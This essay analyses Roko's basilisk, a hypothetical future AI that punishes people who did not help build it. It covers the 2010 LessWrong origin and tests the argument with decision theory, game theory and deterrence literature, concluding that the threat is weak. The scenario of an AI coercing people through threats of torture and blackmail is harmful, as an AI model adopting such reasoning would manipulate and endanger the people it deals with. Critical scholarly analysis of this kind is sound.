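# Should a rational agent help build an AI because it may punish those who refuse? Self-interest, risk for others and joint refusal

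## The threat, its origin and the premises it needs

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI) that punishes people for not having helped to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, decision theory and the long-term future of AI. It is named after the basilisk of European legend, a serpent that kills whoever meets its gaze, because according to the argument, merely learning of the threat exposes a person to it.

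The argument supposes that people will one day build an enormously powerful AI whose goals would be better served if it had existed sooner. The AI cannot change the past, but people alive today can guess how it will behave. If they expect it to torture everyone who knew it was possible and did nothing, some of them will start working on it out of fear. So the AI seems to have a reason to be the kind of AI that tortures those who did nothing. A person who has followed the argument this far knows that the AI is possible. If it comes to exist, it will punish her unless she worked or paid to bring it about, so the argument concludes that she should help.

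In this report, "the punishing AI" means the AI in this story. A helper is a person who works or pays to get it built, and a refuser is a person who knows of the threat but does neither.

### Two posts in July 2010

Roko's post of 22 July 2010, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, starts from the observation that markets make selfish people useful by paying them for what they do for others. Charity has no such mechanism. Someone who gives a large share of her money and time to a very efficient charity takes it from a few people close to her (friends, a partner, children) and spreads it over billions, each of whom gains a tiny amount. Public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies political behaviour, predicts that the small group will retaliate because it has much at stake, while the large group will take no notice because it has little. Friends find the donor odd, possible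 partners keep away, and her standing falls. Roko called this the altruist's burden. He thought that people like himself, who worried about existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), had mostly felt it already.

Roko's evidence was thin. He cited an unnamed figure in the existential-risk movement whose partner had pressed for less involvement, his own troubles with family and friends, and some psychology experiments. When the researchers prompted romantic thoughts, men spent more on conspicuous luxuries, and women helped more in public but not in private. Roko considered these studies only weak evidence. One commenter replied that people resent anything that takes time and money away from them, whether or not it is altruistic. Others said that giving 5% of one's disposable income to an ordinary charity hurts nobody's social life and may make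 the giver happier. Roko agreed about small gifts but answered that the amount of giving that is best for the donor is still well below the amount that is best for everyone.

That claim does not depend on the psychology. Everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they contributed to it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others, a problem economists call free riding.

The next day Roko posted a sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, reproduces the central paragraph in its article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko imagined a good outcome, in which an AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes the single power in the world, acting for humanity's good. He had in mind a design that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had named coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky explained "volition"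 with the example of a person who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. She guesses that it is in box A, but it is in box B. She decides to take A, but in a sense she wants B, and that want is her volition. An AI of this kind would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

Roko suggested that such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act one might not otherwise choose when the time comes. Potential donors who foresaw the punishment would give more, making a good outcome more likely. The RationalWiki article adds that more than 150,000 people die every day, many of whom a benevolent AI could have saved. On a utilitarian view, which ranks acts by the total welfare they produce, the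 suffering of some donors might be justified if it made the AI arrive earlier. Roko himself called the punishment unjust.

The first post makes the threat's function clear. Charity lacks a private penalty for not giving, and the threat supplies one that would weigh on a donor much more than her family's competing demands. This would solve the AI's free-rider problem, but it also adds to the donors' burden, and the "trick" of the title was Roko's way out for them. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor precommits to giving away any lottery winnings, then buys a ticket. In some branch she wins and hands over a fortune, and Roko thought that this would count as keeping her side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

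In this version, the punishment would fall on people who were already giving, perhaps on the less generous half of them. Those who had never taken an interest in existential risk would live in a world of "fun and plenty". Giving more out of fear would not make a donor safe, since Roko thought that reasoning in this way made the AI even more likely to want to punish her. A threat is most worth making against someone who responds to it. He added that one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had founded, had already had nightmares about the idea.

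### How the popular version differs

Popular retellings leave out most of this. The Conversation said everyone faces a choice between helping to create an all-powerful AI and becoming obsolete, or declining and risking eternal punishment. IFLScience quoted Roko's sentence about donors, then widened the threat to anyone who knew about the future AI and failed to act. In the popular version, the AI need not be benevolent, and hearing of it is enough to make a person a target. The AI also demands help with its own creation, whereas Roko's AI demanded money for reducing existential risk.

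The argument is also now usually presented as a reason to help build the AI, whereas Roko took it as a reason not to build an AI of that kind. In the comments under his post, he proposed changing the plan for a friendly AI to "something that can't use negative incentives" on the people working to reduce existential risk. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates sooner than they would bring donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

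Roko had claimed that if people build this AI, it will torture those who gave too little. Someone who accepts that claim can conclude either that she had better give or that nobody should build the AI. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who tried to correct the record in 2015, wrote that Roko was drawing the second conclusion and that critics had mistaken it for the first. This was one of his main complaints. He also wrote that critics had reported people using the argument to solicit money without citing a case, and he denied that LessWrong's members had accepted the argument. Most who commented had rejected it at once.

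Bensinger has better evidence about Roko's purpose because he has Roko's own comments. Even the RationalWiki article, which likens the basilisk to a device for winning financial support, concedes that Roko wanted to expose a possible flaw in Yudkowsky's design. Still, the misreading is easy to understand, because the warning about the design appeared in the comments, while the post itself offered frightened donors a way to comply. The evidence on how many people believed some version of the argument is poor. One reader told Bensinger that almost nobody accepted Roko's reasoning as it stood but that many members thought something like it plausible, though neither of them had a count.

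The record is poor partly because Yudkowsky deleted the post and its discussion within four hours, after replying angrily in capital letters, and banned the subject from the forum for about five years. He did not think Roko's argument worked, but he later explained that he had feared some repaired variant might, and that he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading ideas of that type. The ban drew far more attention to the post than it would otherwise have had, and Yudkowsky eventually called the deletion "a huge mistake".

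### The ideas behind the threat

The argument borrows several ideas from the theory of rational choice, which need some explaining.

**Expected utility.** An agent who is unsure what will happen can weigh each possible outcome by its probability. If an act *a* may lead to outcomes *o*, its expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*),

where U(*o*) measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own lights. *Politics as Charity*, another LessWrong post, has a small example. Organised dairy farmers have put a tariff on the ballot that would cost a voter named Jane $20,000. She puts her chance of casting the deciding vote at one in a million, so voting against the tariff is worth $20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or two cents, to her. An hour of her time is worth more, and on these figures she stays at home. The same multiplication gives the basilisk its pull. A harm a billion times as bad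 as Jane's loss, at the same one-in-a-million chance, would weigh as much as a certain loss of $20 million. Roko, who later wrote that he wished he had never met these ideas, put the probability that worried him at something like 1 in 500.

The utility in the formula can be selfish, measuring only Jane's own money, or it can include how the tariff affects everyone else who buys milk.

**The prisoner's dilemma.** Two players each choose, without being able to make a binding agreement, whether to cooperate or to defect. One set of payoffs is this:

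| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the other |
| **You defect** | $15 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Two players who both follow this reasoning get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating. Free riding has the same structure with many more players.

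**Newcomb's problem.** The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle in 1960. A very reliable predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A player may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. It did this before she chooses, so her choice can't change what the boxes contain.

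Under causal decision theory, she should take both boxes. On this view, one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, and taking the other box as well adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, players who take both receive $11,000 on average, while players who take only the opaque box receive $990,000.

Logical decision theories instead recommend taking one box. Under these theories, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The predictor made its forecast by working out what the player's reasoning would yield, so her decision to take one box also settles what it predicted. The family includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's later updateless decision theory, and functional decision theory. Causal and logical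 theories also disagree about a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Since the copy will make the same move, both players get $10 if they cooperate or $1 if they defect. A causal reasoner defects because she treats the copy's move as independent of her own, so she gets $1 instead of the $10 that a logical reasoner gets by cooperating.

By cooperating with agents who reason as we do, we make it more likely that they cooperate too. This idea is older than LessWrong. Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality, and Caspar Oesterheld has applied it to agents in distant parts of the universe who could never exchange a signal. This kind of influence, which works through one agent's prediction of another without causal contact between them, is called *acausal*.

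Promises can work acausally, and it seems threats can too. Suppose Alice has the full source code of a program, Bob, that someone is certain to run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Bob does not exist yet and cannot send anything back in time, but Alice can learn what he will do by reading his code, so she has a reason to pay. Roko's scenario puts a potential donor in Alice's place and the future AI in Bob's. But no donor has the AI's source code, so the scenario takes for granted much of what the example stipulates. Whether an AI that already exists would gain anything by carrying out the threat is a separate question.

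### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the popular version has five premises:

1. Someone will probably build a punishing AI, whatever I do.
2. Once it exists, it will punish refusers.
3. The punishment will reach me.
4. A rational agent minimises harm to herself.
5. Helping protects me from the punishment.

Therefore I should help to build it.

Critics have mostly attacked the second and third premises. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four assumptions that hardly anyone outside LessWrong shares. The RationalWiki article lists six background ideas: a superintelligence that preserves human values, a numerical form of utilitarianism, the claim that a simulated copy of a person is that person, many quantum worlds, timeless decision theory and acausal trade. Utilitarianism is supposed to give the AI its motive under premise 2, and timeless decision theory is supposed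 to give it its means of influence.

Premise 3 depends on when the AI arrives. It could seize anyone still alive, but the argument also addresses people who may have been dead for centuries by then. Roko supposed that the AI would simulate them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulation. The RationalWiki article objects that the AI would need a vast amount of data about each person, most of which would be permanently lost. The premise also depends on whether the copy is the same person. Yudkowsky holds that an accurate enough copy of a person is that person, and that she should care about it as she cares about herself. Someone who regards the copy as a stranger with her memories may pity it, but has no selfish reason to fear what happens to it, so the AI gains nothing by threatening it.

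Most retellings are vague about how much help premise 5 requires. Roko set the standard at everything a donor could spare, and by his account half of those who already gave might fall short. If the standard is that high, a modest contribution does not protect the person who makes it.

The first premise combines a forecast with a second claim, in the words "whatever I do", that one person's refusal makes no difference. For a single individual among thousands of possible helpers this may be close to true, just as it is nearly true that Jane's vote will not decide the tariff. It is false for all of them together, because an AI that needs human builders will not exist if nobody builds it. The premise treats everyone else's conduct as settled, although the others may be weighing the same argument and could refuse as well. It also fits poorly with premise 2, because threatening people would gain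 the AI nothing unless helpers together affect whether it arrives or how soon. The argument therefore requires that people have an effect as a group but almost none individually, and a reader who considers only her own choice will not notice that the group has a choice too.

Premise 4 seldom appears in print. It applies rational egoism, the claim that an act is rational only if it best serves the agent's own interests. None of the six ideas in RationalWiki's background amounts to that claim, and utilitarianism contradicts it. In the original scenario, the AI weighs everyone's welfare, while the donor it threatens is expected to weigh only her own, even though she came to its notice by giving money to help others. The premise also leaves out how helping affects other people. If the AI keeps its threat, each helper who makes it more likely to exist also makes it more likely that refusers will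 suffer. Without premise 4, the other four premises describe what will happen to helpers and refusers but do not establish whether a rational person should help or refuse.

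## What a purely selfish person should calculate

Even if premise 4 is true and a rational person simply minimises harm to herself, it doesn't follow that she should help. She would certainly give something up by helping, and whether helping protects her depends on several probabilities that the popular version leaves out. A small model makes these probabilities explicit. It is only an illustration, with no source in the literature, and its numbers are not estimates.

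### The costs of helping and refusing

Six quantities matter to her:

- *c* is the cost of helping, in money, time and effort.
- *H* is the harm she suffers if the AI punishes her, in the same units as *c*.
- *p* is the chance that someone builds the punishing AI if she refuses.
- *d* is the amount by which her help raises that chance.
- *r* is the chance that the AI, once it exists, punishes a refuser.
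- *e* is the chance that it punishes a helper anyway.

A refuser suffers *H* only if the AI comes to exist and then punishes her, so her expected cost is *prH*. A helper pays *c* whatever happens. She also faces an AI that is slightly more likely to exist, and it may punish her all the same, so her expected cost is *c* + (*p* + *d*)*eH*. Helping is the cheaper choice only if

*H*[*pr* − (*p* + *d*)*e*] > *c*.

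The formula leaves out any harm her help causes other people, because a purely selfish person gives it no weight. It also treats *p* as fixed, although *p* depends on what everyone else does. It allows any value of *r*, but *r* may be close to zero if the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone.

Let *c* = 100, *p* = 1/100 and *r* = 1/1,000. The table shows how much a selfish person loses by refusing, and how much she loses by helping under each of two assumptions. The first is that helpers are perfectly safe. The second is that the AI is as likely to punish a helper as a refuser, and that her help raises the chance that it exists by one in a thousand.

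| Harm (*H*) | Refusing | Helping, if *e* = 0 | Helping, if *e* = *r* and *d* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 111 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 | 110,100 |

If helpers are safe, the tipping point is at *H* = 10 million, so refusing is better at 1 million and helping is better at 100 million. This is the case described in the popular version of the argument, and here a severe enough threat does make helping the better choice. But if *e* equals *r*, the bracket in the formula becomes −*dr*, which can't be positive, so refusing is better at every value of *H*. Making the threat worse then only makes helping worse, because the helper has raised the chance of meeting an AI that does not spare her.

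She therefore can't decide whether to help from the size of the threat unless she has evidence that helpers fare better than refusers. The more her help would raise the chance that the AI exists, the larger the helpers' advantage must be. Helping can be in her interest only if *e* is less than *r* multiplied by *p*/(*p* + *d*). For a small donor, whose *d* is almost zero, *e* need only be slightly below *r*. For an engineer whose work would double the chance that the AI exists, *e* must be less than half of *r*.

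Roko's own version included no such guarantee. The AI might still punish the less generous half of donors. A donor who can't tell which half she is in could set *e* at half of *r*, which raises the tipping point from 10 million to 20 million if *d* is negligible. She could try to lower *e* by giving more, but that raises *c*. If complete safety costs her 10,000 instead of 100, the tipping point is 1 billion. On Roko's account, *e* also goes back up if she gives out of fear.

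### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The case in which helpers are safe closely resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, or at least taking steps towards belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008), a single paragraph of his *Pensées* contains at least three such arguments, and the name usually refers to the last. That argument assumes that a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and that every other outcome is finite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so believing has the higher expected utility however unlikely it is that God exists.

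In both Pascal's wager and the argument for helping the AI, an enormous stake outweighs a small probability. Pascal offered a reward and the AI threatens a punishment, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic, since only the gap between the outcomes counts. The two cases differ because giving in to the AI makes it more likely to exist, whereas God's existence does not depend on whether anyone wagers on it, so *d* is zero in Pascal's case.

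*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, looks at the people who took the argument seriously and considers what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments. It treats the expectation of a superintelligence with intentions of its own as an example of "implicit religion", which Singler found notable because the community set its ideal of perfected rationality against religion. Her account helps explain why the story affected its first readers so strongly. It doesn't refute the argument, because a frightened reader could accept all of Singler's account and still not know which number in their own calculation is wrong.

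Infinite utilities cause well-known difficulties, and some philosophers have blamed them for the wager's odd conclusion. Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007, uses only finite utilities. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger offers to use magic the next day to give him extra happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the exchange exactly fair, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal now expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

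Pascal had been more careful earlier in the conversation. He thought there was perhaps one chance in a thousand that the mugger would bring back ten times his money, and a much lower chance of 2,000 times his money. His later mistake, if it is one, was to give the same probability to every promise, whatever its size. Baumann (2009) pointed out in reply that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has fixed the probability, so the mugger can choose a prize big enough to make the offer attractive.

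The table above has the same feature, because *r* stays at one in a thousand while *H* grows ten-thousandfold. If *r* were instead always 1,000 divided by *H*, the expected loss from refusing would be 10 in every row, and refusing would always be the better choice. It is reasonable to find a more extreme threat less believable, but if *r* falls more slowly than *H* grows, a large enough threat will still make helping the better choice.

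Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe Pascal's mugging as a threat, which makes it more like the basilisk. In their example, someone who claims to control an infinite universe threatens an AI that values only paperclips. Unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources, they will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale. Miller and his coauthors think the AI would give in even if the probability that the threat was real were as low as one in a trillion. They suggest that such an AI might want to change its own goals so that giving in was no longer the best choice.

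Nobody has received a demand from the punishing AI, as they would from a mugger, so a person who fears it has to work out what it would want. She could just as easily imagine the demands of many other possible AIs.

### Rival AIs and the many-gods objection

Pascal's critics noticed the same gap in the wager. Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way," since a god who saves only Muslims would give the same reason to become a Muslim. Craig Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* shows that this objection helps the unbeliever only if it includes a god who saves unbelievers and annihilates believers. Adding a second god who saves only his own believers leaves her worse off than either kind of believer, because each of them has one chance of salvation and she has none.

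Each god in his table corresponds to an AI. A is the punishing AI of Roko's story. B is a competitor that makes the same demand for itself. C punishes only people who helped to build A or B.

| | If A exists | If B exists | If C exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Help A** | no harm | *H* | *H* |
| **Help B** | *H* | no harm | *H* |
| **Refuse both** | *H* | *H* | no harm |

B gives nobody a reason to refuse. It would punish a refuser and a helper of A alike, so it makes no difference to the choice between them, although it does raise the awkward question of which AI to help. C is the rival that matters. Let *g* be the chance that C exists and punishes a helper of A, and suppose that its punishment is as harsh as A's. Helping A then pays only if

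*H*[*pr* − (*p* + *d*)*e* − *g*] > *c*.

With the earlier figures and *e* at zero, *pr* is one in 100,000. If *g* is a tenth of that, the tipping point rises only from 10 million to about 11 million, but if *g* is nine-tenths of it, the tipping point is 100 million. Once *g* is as large as *pr*, no threat from A is big enough. A itself could also punish those who help it, as C would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mentions a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. In the model, that is an AI for which *e* is greater than *r*.

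Some philosophers take the objection further. They argue that if the stakes are infinite, even the faintest chance of a god who favours sceptics gives unbelief infinite expected utility too, so the unbeliever is as rational as the believer. The same reasoning would apply to the retellings in which the AI's punishment lasts for ever, because if helping and refusing each carried any chance of eternal torment, both would be infinitely bad.

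Duncan rejects this with an example. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and another wins if someone draws the white one. The first ticket is obviously better, and it stays better if the prize is infinite happiness, even though both tickets then have infinite expected utility. He therefore replaces infinity with a finite number as large as one likes. With a stake of that size, the ordinary burdens and pleasures of belief hardly matter, and believing is better only if the god who favours believers is more probable than the god who favours sceptics. By the same reasoning, C cancels A's threat only if C is about as likely as A to exist and carry out its punishment.

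Duncan then argues that the believer can't show that her god is more probable. He grants that a god who favours sceptics sounds far-fetched. But the evidence for the believer's god comes from scripture, which he argues is unreliable because the Gospels contradict one another and were written decades after the events by people who had not witnessed them. There is no scripture about the punishing AI, so anyone who wants to show that A is likelier than C can only reason about what goals such machines would have.

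In that respect, A has some advantage. Almost any AI with goals would achieve more of them by existing sooner, whereas C has to care about what people once did for a different machine. People who fear the basilisk add that A's threat is the famous one, and that a threat can only influence people who have thought of it. But an AI competing with A would have a motive to frighten off A's helpers, just as A has a motive to recruit them. An AI that cared about human welfare might also want to deter people from building torturers, though it seems the least likely of all to inflict *H* on anyone.

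These considerations probably don't balance exactly, so the many-gods objection doesn't prove that refusing is best. But it does show that the result depends on tiny differences between the two chances. If *H* is a trillion, a difference of one in a billion is worth 1,000, which is ten times what the person gives up by helping (*c*). Nobody can estimate so precisely what machines that don't exist would want. Someone who has no reason to think either chance is larger has only *c* to consider, and it favours refusing.

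### Whether a large enough threat must win

Suppose she has nevertheless concluded that helpers are safe and that no rival matters. Then for any *pr* above zero, however small, some *H* makes helping the better choice. Decision theorists call this feature of expected utility *fanaticism*. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it in terms of gains: for any finite benefit and any probability above zero, some much greater benefit at that probability is better than the first benefit for certain. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which develops a way of comparing infinite values, points out that similar problems arise in large finite cases and doubts that changing how one handles infinity would solve them.

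There are serious arguments for fanaticism, though most people find it absurd. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. A common argument for choosing the tiny chance uses a series of small steps, and it also applies to harms. Most people would rather suffer some definite harm than run a 99% risk of a vastly worse one. They would also prefer that 99% risk to a 98.01% risk of something vastly worse still. If each step cuts the risk by one-hundredth in this way, the risk is below one in 100,000 after 1,146 steps. If each step is right, and if preferring X to Y and Y to Z means preferring X to Z, then a selfish person should accept the definite harm to avoid the tiny risk. Accepting the loss *c* to escape the AI is a choice of this kind.

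Barrett (2024) opposes fanaticism in *In Defence of Moderation*, calling it extremely counterintuitive. A person can avoid it by limiting how much badness they assign to any outcome, or by ignoring probabilities that are small enough.

**Bounded utility.** Suppose that, as a punishment gets worse, its weight in her calculation rises towards 5 million but never reaches it. For example, a harm *H* could have the weight 5 million × *H*/(*H* + 5 million). If *pr* is one in 100,000, refusing adds less than 50 to her expected loss, however severe the threatened punishment. Helping adds 100, so she refuses. This result requires a low enough bound. If the bound were 50 million, refusing could add almost 500, and a severe enough threat would again give her reason to help.

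The drawback is that she becomes nearly indifferent between terrible fates. On this formula a harm of 100 million weighs about 4.76 million, and a harm a hundred times greater weighs about 5 million. She would therefore prefer a gamble with a 95% chance of the greater harm and a 5% chance of no harm to the certainty of the smaller one. She must also deny that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, which Bostrom's Pascal found obvious, and that 2,000 days of torture are twice as bad as 1,000. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint on the design of AI systems, objects that such a bound seems ad hoc because it changes what the agent cares about in order to rescue the theory.

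**Ignoring small probabilities.** Whether an agent can ignore the threat depends on where the cutoff is set. One proposal, called tail discounting, leaves out the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a total probability of perhaps 0.01%. The threat in the example has a probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, so it would be ignored. Razdan would ignore any hypothesis less likely than a complete breakdown of the agent's own reasoning, and suggests that for a well-designed machine this chance might be one in 10 billion or less. The threat is far more likely than that, so such a machine would have to consider it. A human being's reasoning presumably breaks down much more often, so a frightened person could ignore much larger probabilities than a machine could. Roko's figure of one in 500 is above most proposed cutoffs.

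With a fixed line, she would have to ignore every outcome when all of them are improbable, as in a lottery with enough tickets. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised this objection in 1951. The result can also depend on how finely she describes the danger. Suppose the line is at one in a million and the AI is equally likely to arrive in any of 10,000 months. The threat as a whole is above the line, but the threat for each month is one in a billion, so she would ignore every one of them. Tail discounting avoids this problem, but if she already faced a one-in-ten chance of the same fate from another source, an extra 0.001% would no longer be in the tail, and she would have to count it in full.

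Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, rejects both fanaticism and the most sweeping attempts to avoid it. He argues against fanaticism using gambles like the St Petersburg lottery, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with each toss. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. A fanatic can always construct a gamble that she prefers to any of its prizes, so whatever she wins, she will want to exchange it for a new ticket.

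A rule that ignores every small shift in probability does no better, because a person who follows it can make a series of exchanges, judge each one an improvement, and end up with exactly what she started with. Suppose she faces a draw with 1,000 equally likely tickets, each worth 2,000 years of happy life. Someone offers her an extra year on every ticket in exchange for 1,000 years off ticket 1. She ignores the loss because it affects only one chance in a thousand, so she accepts. She then accepts the same offer for ticket 2, and so on through all the tickets. By the end, each ticket has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000, so it is again worth 2,000.

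Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks. For example, a person may have bounded utilities, in which case some threats will never change her decision, however large they are. His main subject is moral choice, and he argues that in practice any reasonable view will very often recommend the same choice as expected value, with real freedom to differ only in sufficiently extreme cases. One chance in 100,000 is not very extreme. A selfish person who believed that figure, and also believed that helpers were safe, would find it hard to justify refusing just because the probability was small. She would do better to question her reasons for believing either claim.

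## Whether the AI would have a reason to carry out the threat

A selfish person's calculation depends heavily on *r*, the chance that the AI punishes a refuser once it exists. Premise 2 assumes *r* is close to one. That would be reasonable if the threat were credible, meaning the AI would have a reason to punish someone who defied it. But by the time the AI can punish anyone, the people whose help it wanted have already helped or refused.

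### Working backwards from the last move

Game theorists treat this as a game in which the players move in turn. A person first helps or refuses. If nobody builds the AI, the game ends. If the AI exists and she refused, it decides whether to punish her. In this example, her help would make the AI exist sooner, other people will eventually build it if she refuses, and it never punishes helpers. The figures below are invented and include a small loss to the AI for punishing, because punishing uses resources.

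| What happens | Result for the person | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −100 | 1,000 |
| She refuses and the AI spares her | 0 | 900 |
| She refuses and the AI punishes her | −1 million | 899 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. An AI facing a refuser gets 900 if it spares her and 899 if it punishes her. Nothing it does now can change when it came into existence, so it spares her. The person can work this out in advance. She would lose 100 by helping and nothing by refusing, so she refuses. Making the punishment a thousand times worse for her does not change this result, because the AI's choice depends only on its own payoffs.

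In another pair of plans, the AI would punish any refuser, and the person helps. This pair is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own plan. Given the AI's plan, she would be much worse off refusing, and the AI has no reason to change a plan that it never has to carry out. In work published in 1965 and 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten excluded equilibria of this kind by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. The plan to punish fails this test at the point where she has refused. The only pair that passes is the one in which she refuses and the AI spares her.

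In the table, punishing the refuser is only slightly worse for the AI than sparing her, which fits an AI that is indifferent to people. Roko's AI was supposed to care about human welfare, so by its own standards sparing her would be much better than making her suffer. Yudkowsky rejected Roko's version partly because torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, and he thought it obvious that an AI acting on those values would never use either.

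### Why the AI cannot commit itself in time

The AI would do better if something forced it to punish refusers and the person knew this. She would then help, and the AI would get 1,000 without losing anything by punishing her. The economist Thomas Schelling explored this kind of advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) summarises his point that someone trying to deter another person may gain from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. A small country can deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resisting would be suicidal. A government can also hand its weapons to people known to be eager for revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

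These methods work only if they are in place before the other side acts and the other side knows about them. A government can build its machine while the enemy is still deciding whether to attack, but the AI doesn't exist yet when people are deciding whether to help. Roko wrote that it might have "precommitted" to punish donors, but it could not bind itself until after the donors had decided. It would then be committing to use resources on a punishment that gains it nothing. Its builders could bind it earlier, but the threat would then be theirs.

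Schelling also described the "threat that leaves something to chance". A country that would never choose nuclear war can still raise the risk that a crisis gets out of hand. Zagare and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, object that this idea is consistent with rational choice only if it assumes that a disinterested third party carries out the irrational act. For the AI, the nearest equivalent is a design fault that makes it hurt people. Such a fault is possible, but it gives nobody a reason to help, since a faulty AI might hurt helpers as readily as refusers.

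### Intending to do what one would have no reason to do

Backward reasoning raises a problem for nuclear deterrence because, as Brams and Kilgour point out in *Optimal Deterrence*, a country under attack would seem to do better by suffering some destruction than by retaliating and bringing on an all-out nuclear exchange. Yet the superpowers went on threatening retaliation. Philosophers who tried to make sense of this produced the best arguments that a rational agent might carry out a pointless threat.

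Kavka considered a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very likely work. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons to hold back. He drew three paradoxical conclusions:

- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
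- A rational and morally good agent can't form that intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- It can therefore be right for her to corrupt herself, perhaps through some programme of re-education, until she is a person who would retaliate.

Kavka was mainly concerned with morality, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) applies the same reasoning to a purely selfish choice. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you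 don't drink.

A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so you have every reason to form the intention. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that you can't simply decide to intend to drink, because our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide though not universal agreement that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

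The punishing AI is in a worse position than the person with the toxin, who has until midnight to form an intention that will earn her something. The AI gains only if people expect punishment while they are deciding whether to help, and it doesn't exist until after they have decided. Even if it could form any intention it liked, intending to punish would gain it nothing.

### Gauthier's defence of carrying out threats

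David Gauthier argued in 1984 that it can be rational to retaliate after deterrence has failed. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Intending to retaliate has the best expected results, so the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too, as long as nothing has happened that the agent did not allow for when she formed the intention. On this view, a rational agent chooses the disposition that will serve her best and then acts on it, even when the act taken alone makes things worse. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier on the structure of the problem and held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

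Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, answered that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be rational and the second irrational without inconsistency. He added that, sadly, the rational act might cause the irrational one.

Mark Vorobej's reply, which MacIntosh also reports, accepts Gauthier's rule but argues that it rules out retaliation. A disposition to retaliate is best only before the attack, while deterrence is still possible. Once the attack has happened, an agent who always acts on the best disposition will drop that one and hold back. She can foresee this, so she could not have sincerely intended to retaliate in the first place. MacIntosh found this reply very compelling but still thought retaliation could be rational, because someone who would be safer if she wanted revenge has a reason to change what she wants.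 But she has to change before her enemy decides whether to attack, and the AI has no chance to do that.

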